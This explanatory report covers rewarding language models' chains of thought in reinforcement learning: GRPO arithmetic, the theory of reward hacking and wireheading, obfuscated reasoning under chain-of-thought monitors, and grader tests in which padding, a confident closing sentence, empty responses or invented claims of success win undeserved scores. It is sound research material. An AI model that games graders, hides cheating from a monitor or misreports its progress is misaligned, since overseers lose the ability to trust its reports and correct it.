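# Letting a language model reward its own chain of thought in reinforcement learning, and why training finds shortcuts in that reward

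## What it means to reward a model's reasoning, and who does the scoring

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before it gives its answer. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually depends only on the answer, so a correct answer earns full marks even if the reasoning is roundabout or wrong.

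Rewarding a model's reasoning means basing the score on the text of its chain of thought as well as its final answer. No simple rule can distinguish good reasoning from bad, so the scorer is usually another language model or the model being trained.

In this report, the policy is the model being trained, and a rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, including the reasoning and the answer. A grader gives each rollout a numerical score, and can be a rule, a separate model, or the policy itself. The reward can depend only on the final answer (an outcome reward) or on the text of the chain of thought (a reasoning reward).

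### One problem, one training step

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained models on grade-school word problems. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days, and the answer is 12.

Suppose a policy is given this problem in training. It writes several rollouts, choosing each token (a word or a piece of one) with some randomness, so the attempts differ. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model, reports 32 questions per training step and 16 rollouts for each question, or 512 rollouts per step, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per rollout for most of the run. A rule graded the maths rollouts by comparing the final answer with the known one,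 and a compiler and a set of tests graded the programming ones.

Of four example rollouts for the same question, rollout A reaches the correct answer, 12, by sound reasoning. Rollout B is a real one from Uesato and colleagues: the model multiplied 3 by 2, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 again and answered 12. Rollout C correctly works out six masks a day and stops there. Rollout D adds up the three numbers in the question and answers 7. An outcome reward gives A and B a score of 1, and C and D a score of 0.

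The training algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the rollout did better or worse than its siblings. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from its earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). If the rewards in a group of rollouts have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of a rollout with reward $r_i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

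The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5 here, so A and B get an advantage of +1 while C and D get −1. If only A had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58, so a correct answer gets a larger advantage when it is rare. Training adjusts the policy's weights to make the tokens of A and B more probable in their contexts and those of C and D less probable, in proportion to the advantage. A cap on each update and a penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model keep the change small.

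The reward also trains the reasoning, even though the grader looked only at the answer. GRPO with an outcome reward assigns one advantage to every token in the rollout, so the sentence about two days in a day gets the same advantage as the "12" at the end. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare the chain of thought under outcome rewards to a network's internal activations, because nobody supervises it directly and training shapes it only through its contribution to a well-scored answer. DeepSeek's model learned to write longer chains of thought and recheck its steps, though nobody rewarded either habit directly.

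A and B also get the same score, because a grader that reads only answers cannot favor the one with sound reasoning. Now suppose a second grader reads the reasoning and gives it a score between 0 and 1, which the trainer adds to the answer score.

| Rollout | Answer score | Advantage from the answer alone | Reasoning score | Advantage from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound, answers 12 | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.52 |
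| B: unsound, answers 12 | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | +0.17 |
| C: sound but unfinished, answers 6 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.5 | −0.51 |
| D: unsound, answers 7 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.18 |

The marks are invented, and the advantages are calculated from them using the formula. B loses most of its reinforcement, and C gets some credit for the half it did properly. But the formula applies in the same way to an undeserved mark. If D's working were fluent enough to get a full reasoning score, its advantage would rise from −1.18 to −0.23 and C's would fall to −1.15. Training would then discourage C's careful, unfinished attempt far more than D's confident, wrong one.

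A grader can also score each step separately. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and every later step, so a low score on the third step reduces the advantage of tokens in the first three steps but not the fourth.

In practice the two rewards overlap more than their definitions suggest. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training that rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right tags, with the same weight as the reward for a correct answer. The later model's training also rewarded the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. Its safety grader scored the whole response, including the reasoning, but its helpfulness grader scored only the final summary, because the company wanted to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible. Korbak and colleagues point out that even when no grader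 scores the reasoning, training answers to look good may also make the reasoning look good, since much the same weights produce both.

### Where the score comes from

Researchers have tried graders of very different kinds, and what each of them needs from outside the policy varies just as widely.

| Source of the score | How it works | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| A separate step scorer | A second model scores each step of the reasoning | Labels on steps, from people or derived from correct answers |
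| The policy judging its own work | The policy grades its own rollout and the grade enters the reward | Nothing in the bare form; labels if a trained verifier checks the grades |
| The policy writing the criteria | The policy writes rubrics (written criteria) and a grader checks the reasoning against them | A model to do the checking, and correct answers to select the rubrics |
| The policy's agreement or confidence | A rollout scores well if it matches the other rollouts, or if the policy was sure of its tokens | Nothing |
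| A monitor for misbehaviour | A separate model reads the chain of thought, and a flag lowers the reward | A description of the misbehaviour; no correct answers |

The step scorer, or process reward model, is the oldest of these and the most expensive to build. Its labels may record either whether a step is correct in itself or how likely it is to lead to the right answer, according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

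*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) describes the simplest form of self-judgment. The policy writes a response, then a grade between 0 and 1, and that grade is the entire reward. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more guarded arrangement, in which the policy writes a proof and an assessment of that proof, and a separate verifier scores both. Mathematicians' scores were used to train the verifier, so the reward still depends indirectly on outside labels.

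In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the policy proposes rubrics, such as avoiding tangents, and a separate model that isn't updated during training checks whether each chain of thought meets them. A rubric counts only if, across rollouts of the same question, meeting it correlates with reaching the known correct answer (above 0.2) and some rollouts fail it.

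Rewards based on agreement among a policy's rollouts or on its confidence need nothing from outside the policy. They are self-rewards, a term that also covers rewards from the policy's own judgments. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods into two families. Majority voting treats the most common answer among the rollouts as correct. Certainty-based rewards use the policy's own probabilities. One of them, "self-certainty", measures how far the policy's next-token predictions are from an even spread over the whole vocabulary, averaged over every token of the rollout. Majority voting is not strictly a reasoning reward because it uses only the answers, but it changes the reasoning indirectly, as any outcome reward does. Self-certainty also covers the reasoning tokens, but it is as high for a false step as for a true one when the policy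 is equally confident in both.

Unlike all of these, the monitor checks the reasoning for misbehavior and does not judge its quality. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) prompted GPT-4o to read a coding model's chain of thought for signs that it was cheating on its tests. In some training runs, the coding model's reward was lowered whenever the monitor flagged cheating.

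Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that the less a grader's feedback rests on independent evidence, the more vulnerable it is to exploitation and to errors that the policy and grader share.

### Why some developers want it and others refuse

One reason to reward reasoning is that it can provide a training signal when outcome rewards do not. When every rollout on a hard question is wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question adds nothing to the update. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of a group of eight failed attempts. A reasoning score could still rank those eight. Even when some rollouts succeed, an outcome reward is a single number for thousands of tokens, and as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, it cannot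 show which step caused the success or failure.

Other tasks have no final answer to compare with a key. A proof consists of the whole derivation, and creative writing and open-ended questions may have many good responses. Reinforcement learning on these tasks requires a grader that exercises some judgment.

Rollout B reaches the right answer through wrong working. Uesato and colleagues counted such cases separately because checking the final answer doesn't catch them, whereas anyone with the answer key can throw out bad reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. A pupil who reads B learns something false. Uesato and colleagues also argue that judging the process is safer, because if people score each action on its own merits, a policy gains nothing from actions that corrupt the later measurement of results.

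The first objection is that the grader's score is only a proxy for quality. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, and formal accounts suggest that optimization will tend towards it wherever the two differ. Wireheading is the extreme case, in which the policy controls the measurement itself, for example by awarding itself full marks. Africa and Ting separate the terms because ordinary reward hacking calls for a better-specified reward, whereas wireheading calls for a design in which the policy cannot reach its own reward signal. *DeepSeek-R1* left neural graders out of its reasoning tasks, citing reward hacking. Although the risk remained, DeepSeek trained one ten months later for *DeepSeekMath-V2*, because proofs gave it no answer to check.

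Another objection would apply even if graders judged quality perfectly. It concerns monitorability, the extent to which an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought. At present, people can often learn what a model is doing this way, and Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. First, in the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, any long enough sequence of dependent reasoning steps has to pass through the written text, which works as a kind of scratch memory. Second, models tend to write down their plans even when they don't need to.

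Only the first of these is a constraint, and even it does not guarantee that the incriminating part of the reasoning appears in readable form. A policy can avoid a penalty on reasoning that reveals cheating by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it, and a grader that reads only the text gives both the same score. In the second case, called obfuscated reasoning, the policy continues to misbehave but its chain of thought no longer shows it. OpenAI therefore recommends against strong optimization pressure on the chains of thought of its most capable class of models. Korbak and colleagues think a developer might reasonably supervise the reasoning if doing so made models much safer and only slightly harder to monitor.

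### Better answers and honest reasoning

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The first is whether a reasoning reward improves the answers, as judged by a check not used in training. The second is whether the chain of thought remains a faithful record that people can use to see what the model is doing. A reward could raise accuracy while training the policy to leave its shortcuts out of the chain of thought, or it could keep the record faithful without improving the answers.

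Sound reasoning is easy to mistake for honest reasoning, meaning reasoning that accurately records how the policy got its answer. Rollout B is nonsense as English, but the policy may well have reached 12 through the multiplication in it, in which case the bad explanation is an accurate record. Rewarding sound steps would remove the nonsense, but it might change how the policy computes the answer or only tidy the prose. The grader can't tell which happened, because it sees only the prose. Uesato and colleagues caution that written steps do not necessarily represent what happens inside the network.

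Four kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Theory can show which behaviour a reward favours under stated assumptions, but not whether a real training run will produce it. Tests of graders show which kinds of bad reasoning score well, but not whether a policy would find them during training. Training experiments give the most direct evidence of cause and effect, because researchers can train the same policy with and without the reward, but the models are often far smaller than commercial ones. AI companies' reports on their own training cover the large models, but usually lack a clean comparison run.

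Observing a finished model can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for in training, but it rarely shows which reward produced that behaviour, and good behaviour can mislead the observer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. On those levels this looks identical to seeking the coin, so an observer has to move the coin to tell which behaviour the agent learned.

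## Theory: why training finds shortcuts in a reasoning reward

Reinforcement learning can spread a shortcut through a model's reasoning even if the model has no goals and nothing inside the network represents the grader. If a pattern of wording appears by chance and scores better than the alternatives, training makes rollouts with that pattern more common.

### When every answer is wrong

Suppose, with invented scores, that all four rollouts on a hard problem give a wrong answer. The trainer adds the reasoning score, multiplied by 0.5, to the answer score. One rollout contains many phrases like "let me verify this step" but no actual checks, and the grader gives its reasoning 0.9. The other three get 0.3 each.

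No rollout gets any reward for its answer, so the total rewards are 0.45 for the padded rollout and 0.15 for each of the other three. Subtracting the mean of 0.225 leaves +0.225 and −0.075. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, about 0.13, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. Under an outcome reward, a single correct answer among four would also get +1.73, so the update reinforces padding here as strongly as it would reinforce solving the problem.

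The weight cancels, because lowering it from 0.5 to 0.05 makes both the rewards and their standard deviation ten times smaller. The size of the grader's preference cancels too. When one rollout in a group of $n$ beats the rest and the rest tie, its advantage is $\sqrt{n-1}$, whether it won by 0.6 or by 0.006. In a group of 16, the size DeepSeek used, that advantage is +3.87.

Now suppose one of the three plain rollouts had the right answer.

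| Rollout | Reasoning score | All wrong, weight 0.5 | All wrong, weight 0.05 | One right, weight 0.5 | One right, weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded, wrong | 0.9 | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.06 | −0.53 |
| Plain, right in the mixed group | 0.3 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.65 | +1.73 |
| Plain, wrong (two of these) | 0.3 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.80 | −0.60 |

In the mixed group, the correct answer gets nearly all the credit, and the weight matters again. The padded rollout would outrank the correct one only if the weight were above 1.67. It still does better than the unpadded wrong ones, but a small weight nearly removes this benefit.

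*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same cancellation for training that uses the rollouts' majority answer as the answer key. When all the rollouts agree, an auxiliary reward with any positive weight produces advantages of the usual size. The unanimous answer may also be wrong. This is a particular danger with majority voting, which can collapse onto one wrong answer.

Ties are common. *PAPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a reward for correct answers only, and the share of training data with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training. If a reasoning score had been added, it alone would have determined the update on that data. The strongest argument for such a score comes from groups where every answer is right, because there it could favour a rigorous derivation over a lucky guess, though whether it does depends entirely on the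 grader.

Some trainers skip the division by the standard deviation, so the weight still affects the size of the advantage. At a weight of 0.05, the padded rollout's advantage is only +0.0225, but it is still the only rollout in the all-wrong group that training reinforces.

### How a trait spreads

The effect of one update on a habit has a simple formula. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts that have some trait, such as padding. In the simplest model of training, each rollout's probability grows or shrinks by a percentage proportional to its advantage. The change in the trait's share is then

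$$\Delta p = \eta \, p(1-p)\left(\bar{A}_{\text{with}} - \bar{A}_{\text{without}}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the bracket is the average advantage of rollouts with the trait minus that of rollouts without it. The factor $p(1-p)$ measures how much the rollouts vary in the trait, so it is zero when none or all of them have it. In the all-wrong group, $p$ is 0.25 and the gap in advantage is 2.31, so the share of padded rollouts rises by 0.43 times the learning rate. The formula has the same form as the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection.

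This kind of growth looks slow at first, then sudden. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of padding by 1.1. Padding that appears in 1% of rollouts would then need about 48 updates to reach 50% and another 48 to reach 99%. GRPO gives rare high scores larger advantages, which speeds up the early part.

The formula also depends only on correlation. If padded rollouts tend to be long or sound confident, training that increases padding also increases length and confidence, even if the grader ignores both.

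A real network doesn't treat rollouts separately, because an update on one changes the probability of others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) includes this effect. Leaving out noise and some correction terms, its equation for the probability $\pi$ of rollout $i$ is

$$\Delta \pi_i \approx \eta \, \pi_i \sum_j \pi_j K_{ij} A_j$$

The term $K_{ij}$ measures how much an update on rollout $j$ also affects rollout $i$, which may belong to a different problem, so padding learned on algebra can also appear in geometry. The leading $\pi_i$ makes common behaviour gain more, in absolute terms, than rare behaviour with the same support. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a blog post from the research group Geodesic, calls this pattern "rich-get-richer" and uses it to study how much a model's habits before reinforcement learning affect the outcome.

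Both equations describe idealized policies. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, studies real training runs. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it across several models and training pipelines. It argues that discussion of how traits spread has been mostly qualitative, and that developers need to know which pressure favours a misaligned trait before they can remove the cause. For a reasoning reward, a measurement like this could help separate padding that spread because the grader rewarded it from padding that merely accompanied correct answers.

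### When a proxy can be hacked

All of this assumes that a high-scoring shortcut exists. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy reward is free of them. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

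$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

So moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the proxy and makes the true result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, a higher score never means a worse result for the owner, even though the proxy ignores the kitchen.

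When the reasoning reward has a weight of 0.5, a policy that is never right can earn more than one that is sometimes right. For example, a policy that writes plain reasoning and is right 20% of the time earns 0.2 for answers and 0.15 for reasoning, or 0.35 in total. A policy that always pads its reasoning and is never right earns 0.45.

Skalse and colleagues proved that across a sufficiently rich set of policies, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The proof is short for policies that can pick a plan at random and stick to it. Suppose there is no reversal, meaning no pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. Take one policy that is best by both rewards and one that is worst by both, and mix them in different proportions. Any other policy has the same proxy reward as one of these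 mixtures and the same true reward as one of them. If those two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, which is a reversal. So the two mixtures must always be the same, which means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

The theorem still applies if we consider only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones, but not if we consider a finite list of policies, such as the robot's eight possible cleaning plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this exception by adding the condition that the policies must differ from one another in more than one direction.

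The theorem is weaker evidence against reasoning rewards than it seems. An outcome reward is also hackable if the true goal includes sound working, as rollout B in the mask problem showed. The definition also counts a reward as hackable if any reversal exists, however unlikely training is to reach it. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward may never be hacked in practice, and they call their definition arguably too strict. A network of fixed size also cannot represent every possible policy, so the set of policies that training can reach may not satisfy the theorem's assumption. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for an imperfect grader, but it can't show that one imperfect grader is safer than another.

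*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a more practical threshold, defining reward hacking as optimization that leaves the policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. Padding that raises the score without changing accuracy would not count.

### Rising and then falling

The best-known measurements of what happens as training optimizes a proxy reward come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive to collect, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label which of two responses was better, and trained smaller proxy graders, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising.

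They measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) from the initial policy. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how fast it wears off. The peak, where the slope is zero, is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If the formula still holds that far out, the policy returns to its starting quality at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and nearly the same $\alpha$, so a better grader raised the peak and delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

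Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to the policy moving into text unlike anything in the grader's training data, where a pattern such as "longer answers are better" no longer holds. Random error in the grader can't explain the fall. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for high noise, but true quality still rises with the proxy. When the true reward and the noise have equal variances, half of the gain in proxy score is real. For a reasoning grader, this means that consistently overrating certain phrases is more dangerous than making occasional random mistakes.

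Two other findings go against common expectations. The gold score of a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy as that of a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, so the larger policy did not exploit the grader more. Adding a penalty for distance from the initial policy worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though the paper cautions that this may depend on its settings.

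These experiments used GPT-3-era models and graded ordinary responses to instructions. Gao and colleagues assumed that their policies were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and expected that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model, and that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. Developers therefore have no rule for how much optimization a given dataset can support.

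### Why the shortcut often comes before the skill

An update can reinforce only what the policy already writes. With DeepSeek's 512 rollouts per step, a phrase that appears in one rollout in 100 turns up about five times per step, while a proof technique found in one rollout in 10,000 turns up about once every 20 steps. The phrase may already be in nearly every rollout by the time the technique has appeared a few times.

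Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, base a general hypothesis on this difference in effort. A score compresses many qualities into one number, so a flawed grader can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. Training then gradually shifts the model toward whichever is easier to produce.

A shortcut can also work on every problem, while a real skill helps only on problems that call for it. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, uses a toy model to study one such general pattern, reasoning about how to get reward, which is rare at first but earns reward in every environment. In the model, this pattern can still come to dominate if training is diverse enough, and the rarer it is at the start, the more diversity it needs. A commenter on the post adds that updates must also transfer between environments. Stock self-checking phrases seem likely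 to meet this condition, since they fit any subject. A policy that grades itself has an even more general shortcut, because it can give itself full marks on anything.

Training can also favor a reward because it is more reliable to earn. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) study a policy that can pursue either a main reward, such as correctness, or an easier one, such as brevity. Pursuing the easy reward always earns it, while pursuing the main reward sometimes fails. Let $c$ be the chance that a response earns both rewards, and $\rho$ the chance that an attempt at the main reward otherwise succeeds. If the two rewards are weighted equally, the easy option has the higher expected total whenever $c$ and $\rho$ are below 1. Li and colleagues prove that under GRPO's average update, the policy then converges to the easy option from any starting point. In one simulation, attempts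 at the main reward began at 45% of the policy and the easy option at 5%. Attempts at the main reward became more common at first, but the easy option then took over.

A reasoning reward usually has a lower weight than the answer. If the easy reward has weight $w$ in the same model, the expected advantage of the serious attempt is

$$(1-c)(\rho - w)$$

At a weight of 0.5, the shortcut therefore earns more reward than a serious attempt on problems where the attempt succeeds less than half the time. Lowering the weight reduces the number of these problems, but some will remain as long as there are problems the model can't solve. This fits the experiments by Li and colleagues, in which a lower weight delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another. One of their models, asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, stopped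 working it out and answered "1" in eight tokens, although the correct answer is 4.

Their easy rewards were for outputs such as short answers and fast programs, which a model can produce without reasoning. A good reasoning grader should do better, because sound work would tend to earn both rewards, and the shortcut's advantage disappears as $c$ approaches 1. A grader that a model can satisfy with padding is much more like the reward for short answers, because padding takes no reasoning either.

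Li and colleagues propose giving the easy reward only when the language model has earned the main one. In their theoretical model, this reverses the result. On Qwen3-4B with a brevity reward, it raised the share of problems solved at least once in four tries from 0.220 to 0.581. The drawback for a reasoning reward would be that the score could no longer rank failed attempts.

### How fast, and for which graders

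The convergence proof describes where training ends up after unlimited updates, but a real run may stop long before it gets there. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied when hacking begins in 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes. It defined onset as the first step at which at least half the rollouts cheat. A policy that cheated more before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner, and repeated runs of the same recipe reached it at different times. Using more rollouts per problem made onset earlier, and so did ordering the problems from easy to hard.

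Deng and colleagues then fitted a simple simulator to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict the median onset for a larger one. The simulator's prediction had an error of 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. So the speed is partly predictable, but the prediction relies on data from the particular setup, not on general theory.

Cheating can also stop spreading partway through training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), coding models trained on easier problems cheated less, and doubling the run from 400 to 800 steps left the rate of cheating almost unchanged. This is plausibly because once honest solutions also earn full marks, honest and cheating rollouts get the same reward, so training stops favoring cheating. A reasoning score could break those ties in favor of either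 honest solutions or cheating.

Theory is weakest on the grader itself. The formulas assume that padding scores 0.9 and don't show whether a particular grader would give it that score. The way a trainer combines step scores also matters, since summing positive scores rewards extra steps and taking the lowest score doesn't. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that policies tended to exploit a grader's biases about tone and wording early in training and its bias toward self-praise later. That order would make sense if models adopt a favoured tone more readily than they praise their own work, but predicting it would have required knowing both the policy's habits and the grader's biases.

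## Tests of graders: what makes a bad piece of reasoning score well

Researchers can measure how real graders score padding and similar tricks without training a policy. They take a response, alter something that should not affect its quality, and check whether the score changes.

### One confident sentence

A common remedy for a weak grader is to make it write a critique before it gives a score. *Thinking Reward Models Have a Self-Blind Spot*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested this by training three graders on the same critiques from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated model responses. The scalar grader outputs a number without writing any text. The answer-only grader is a language model that writes just the score. The thinking grader works through several criteria in writing and then gives its score.

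All three graders scored the same responses with and without six surface changes. Five of the changes lowered every grader's scores. The sixth, which added one confident closing sentence, raised the thinking grader's score by 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.30). The scalar grader's score stayed the same, and the answer-only grader's did not rise.

If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of that size lifts a middling response from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The effect is small, but a policy can easily add the sentence to its response to any problem. If the rollouts in a group differ in reward only because of their reasoning scores, and those scores vary about as much as they did in the test, adding the sentence would raise a rollout's advantage under GRPO by roughly 0.2.

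Asking the thinking grader whether a response was gaming it made its scoring slightly worse. Scores for manipulated responses rose by 0.25, from 8.54 to 8.79, while scores for genuine ones rose by 0.21. The tiny difference between these increases matters less than the lack of any penalty for manipulation.

A small outside model, fine-tuned on about 1,400 examples, detected manipulated responses with an AUROC of 0.973. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. The thinking grader's own score gave 0.420. The comparison favours the outside model, which was trained on labelled examples of the trick, but it shows that the trick leaves an obvious trace in the text.

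The paper's explanation is that the critique rationalizes the score rather than determining it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found something similar when models judged sources. Specious numbers swayed four models about as much as a plausible methodology did, whether or not the models reasoned first.

This would explain why the critique failed to catch the closing sentence, but not why the thinking grader did worse than the answer-only one, because a critique with no influence on the score wouldn't make the grader worse. The confident sentence may make the critique more favourable, and the model may then write a score that matches the critique.

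Reasoning before giving a verdict doesn't always make a grader more robust, but it helped in some other tests. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant cues to pairs of responses and checked whether a small grader, Qwen3-4B, kept its verdict. It kept its verdict about 91% of the time with reasoning and 85% without.

### Answers with nothing in them

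Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested graders on a task that should be easier, deciding whether a response to a question matches the correct answer, which they are given. After the policy in one of their training runs collapsed into writing only the opening of a solution, they submitted ten responses with no answer in them, such as a colon or the word "Solution", to graders on five sets of questions. All of these should fail, so any that a grader accepted was a false positive.

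| Grader | Average false-positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a verifier | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained as a verifier with empty openings added | 0.8% | 5.4% |
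| Qwen2.5-7B, trained as a verifier with empty openings added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the newest graders. In the Qwen2.5 family, graders with 7 to 14 billion parameters had low error rates and agreed well with GPT-4o's verdicts, but the error rate rose again in the larger models, with 32 and 72 billion.

Removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate on grade-school maths from 87.6% to zero. A plausible explanation is that a capable grader given the question solves it, matches its own solution to the reference answer, and outputs yes without properly reading the response. On general reasoning questions, where a grader often needs the question to interpret the answer, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

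Having the graders reason before each verdict, then taking a majority vote over five verdicts, lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

The last rows of the table show the results of retraining. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. The 7-billion-parameter grader trained on this data agreed with human verdicts as closely as GPT-4o did, so it hadn't simply learned to reject every solution.

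But most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. They alone took Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 1.1%, even though their labels came from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepts two-thirds of empty responses. The extra fragments mainly helped with the worst cases.

Retraining also addresses only the weaknesses represented in its examples. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, describes another project that retrained graders on the tokens that had fooled them. A fresh search then found new tokens that the retrained graders accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

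### Claims of success

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) comes closer to the grading of reasoning itself. It collected 800 records of AI agents carrying out tasks on websites, each with the agent's reasoning, its actions and screenshots of the pages. A language model rewrote the reasoning and left the actions and screenshots unchanged. Nine graders then decided whether the agent had completed its task.

In one record, the user wanted a hot-spring package starting on March 30, but the agent clicked March 31. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the record a failure with the original reasoning. It changed the verdict to success when the reasoning was rewritten to say that the agent had successfully selected March 30, although the record still showed the click on March 31.

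Inventing progress in this way was the most effective rewrite on average. The table shows its effect on four of the graders, with and without a prompt warning them not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly.

| Grader | False positives with original reasoning | Increase from invented progress | Increase with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.4% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.6% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
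| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 41.9% | 36 points | 32 points |

With the original reasoning, the other five graders had false-positive rates between 7.8% (GPT-5-mini) and 35.6% (Qwen3-VL-8B). A grader's accuracy on ordinary records did not predict how much rewritten reasoning would mislead it. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o had almost the same F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, but claims of invented progress misled GPT-4o far more.

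GPT-5 supplied the verdicts treated as correct for 500 of the 800 records, and only one person checked those verdicts, on 50 tasks. This casts some doubt on the base rates but less on the main result, because if a grader changes its verdict when the actions and screenshots are identical, one of the two verdicts must be wrong.

Warnings and similar defences made graders miss more real successes. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that they mostly made the graders stricter without making them better at telling real progress from fake. Hiding the reasoning altogether keeps it from misleading the grader, but o4-mini then recognized up to 13 percentage points fewer of the real successes. Graders are given the reasoning because, when it is honest, it helps them make sense of the actions.

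### How the surface features compare

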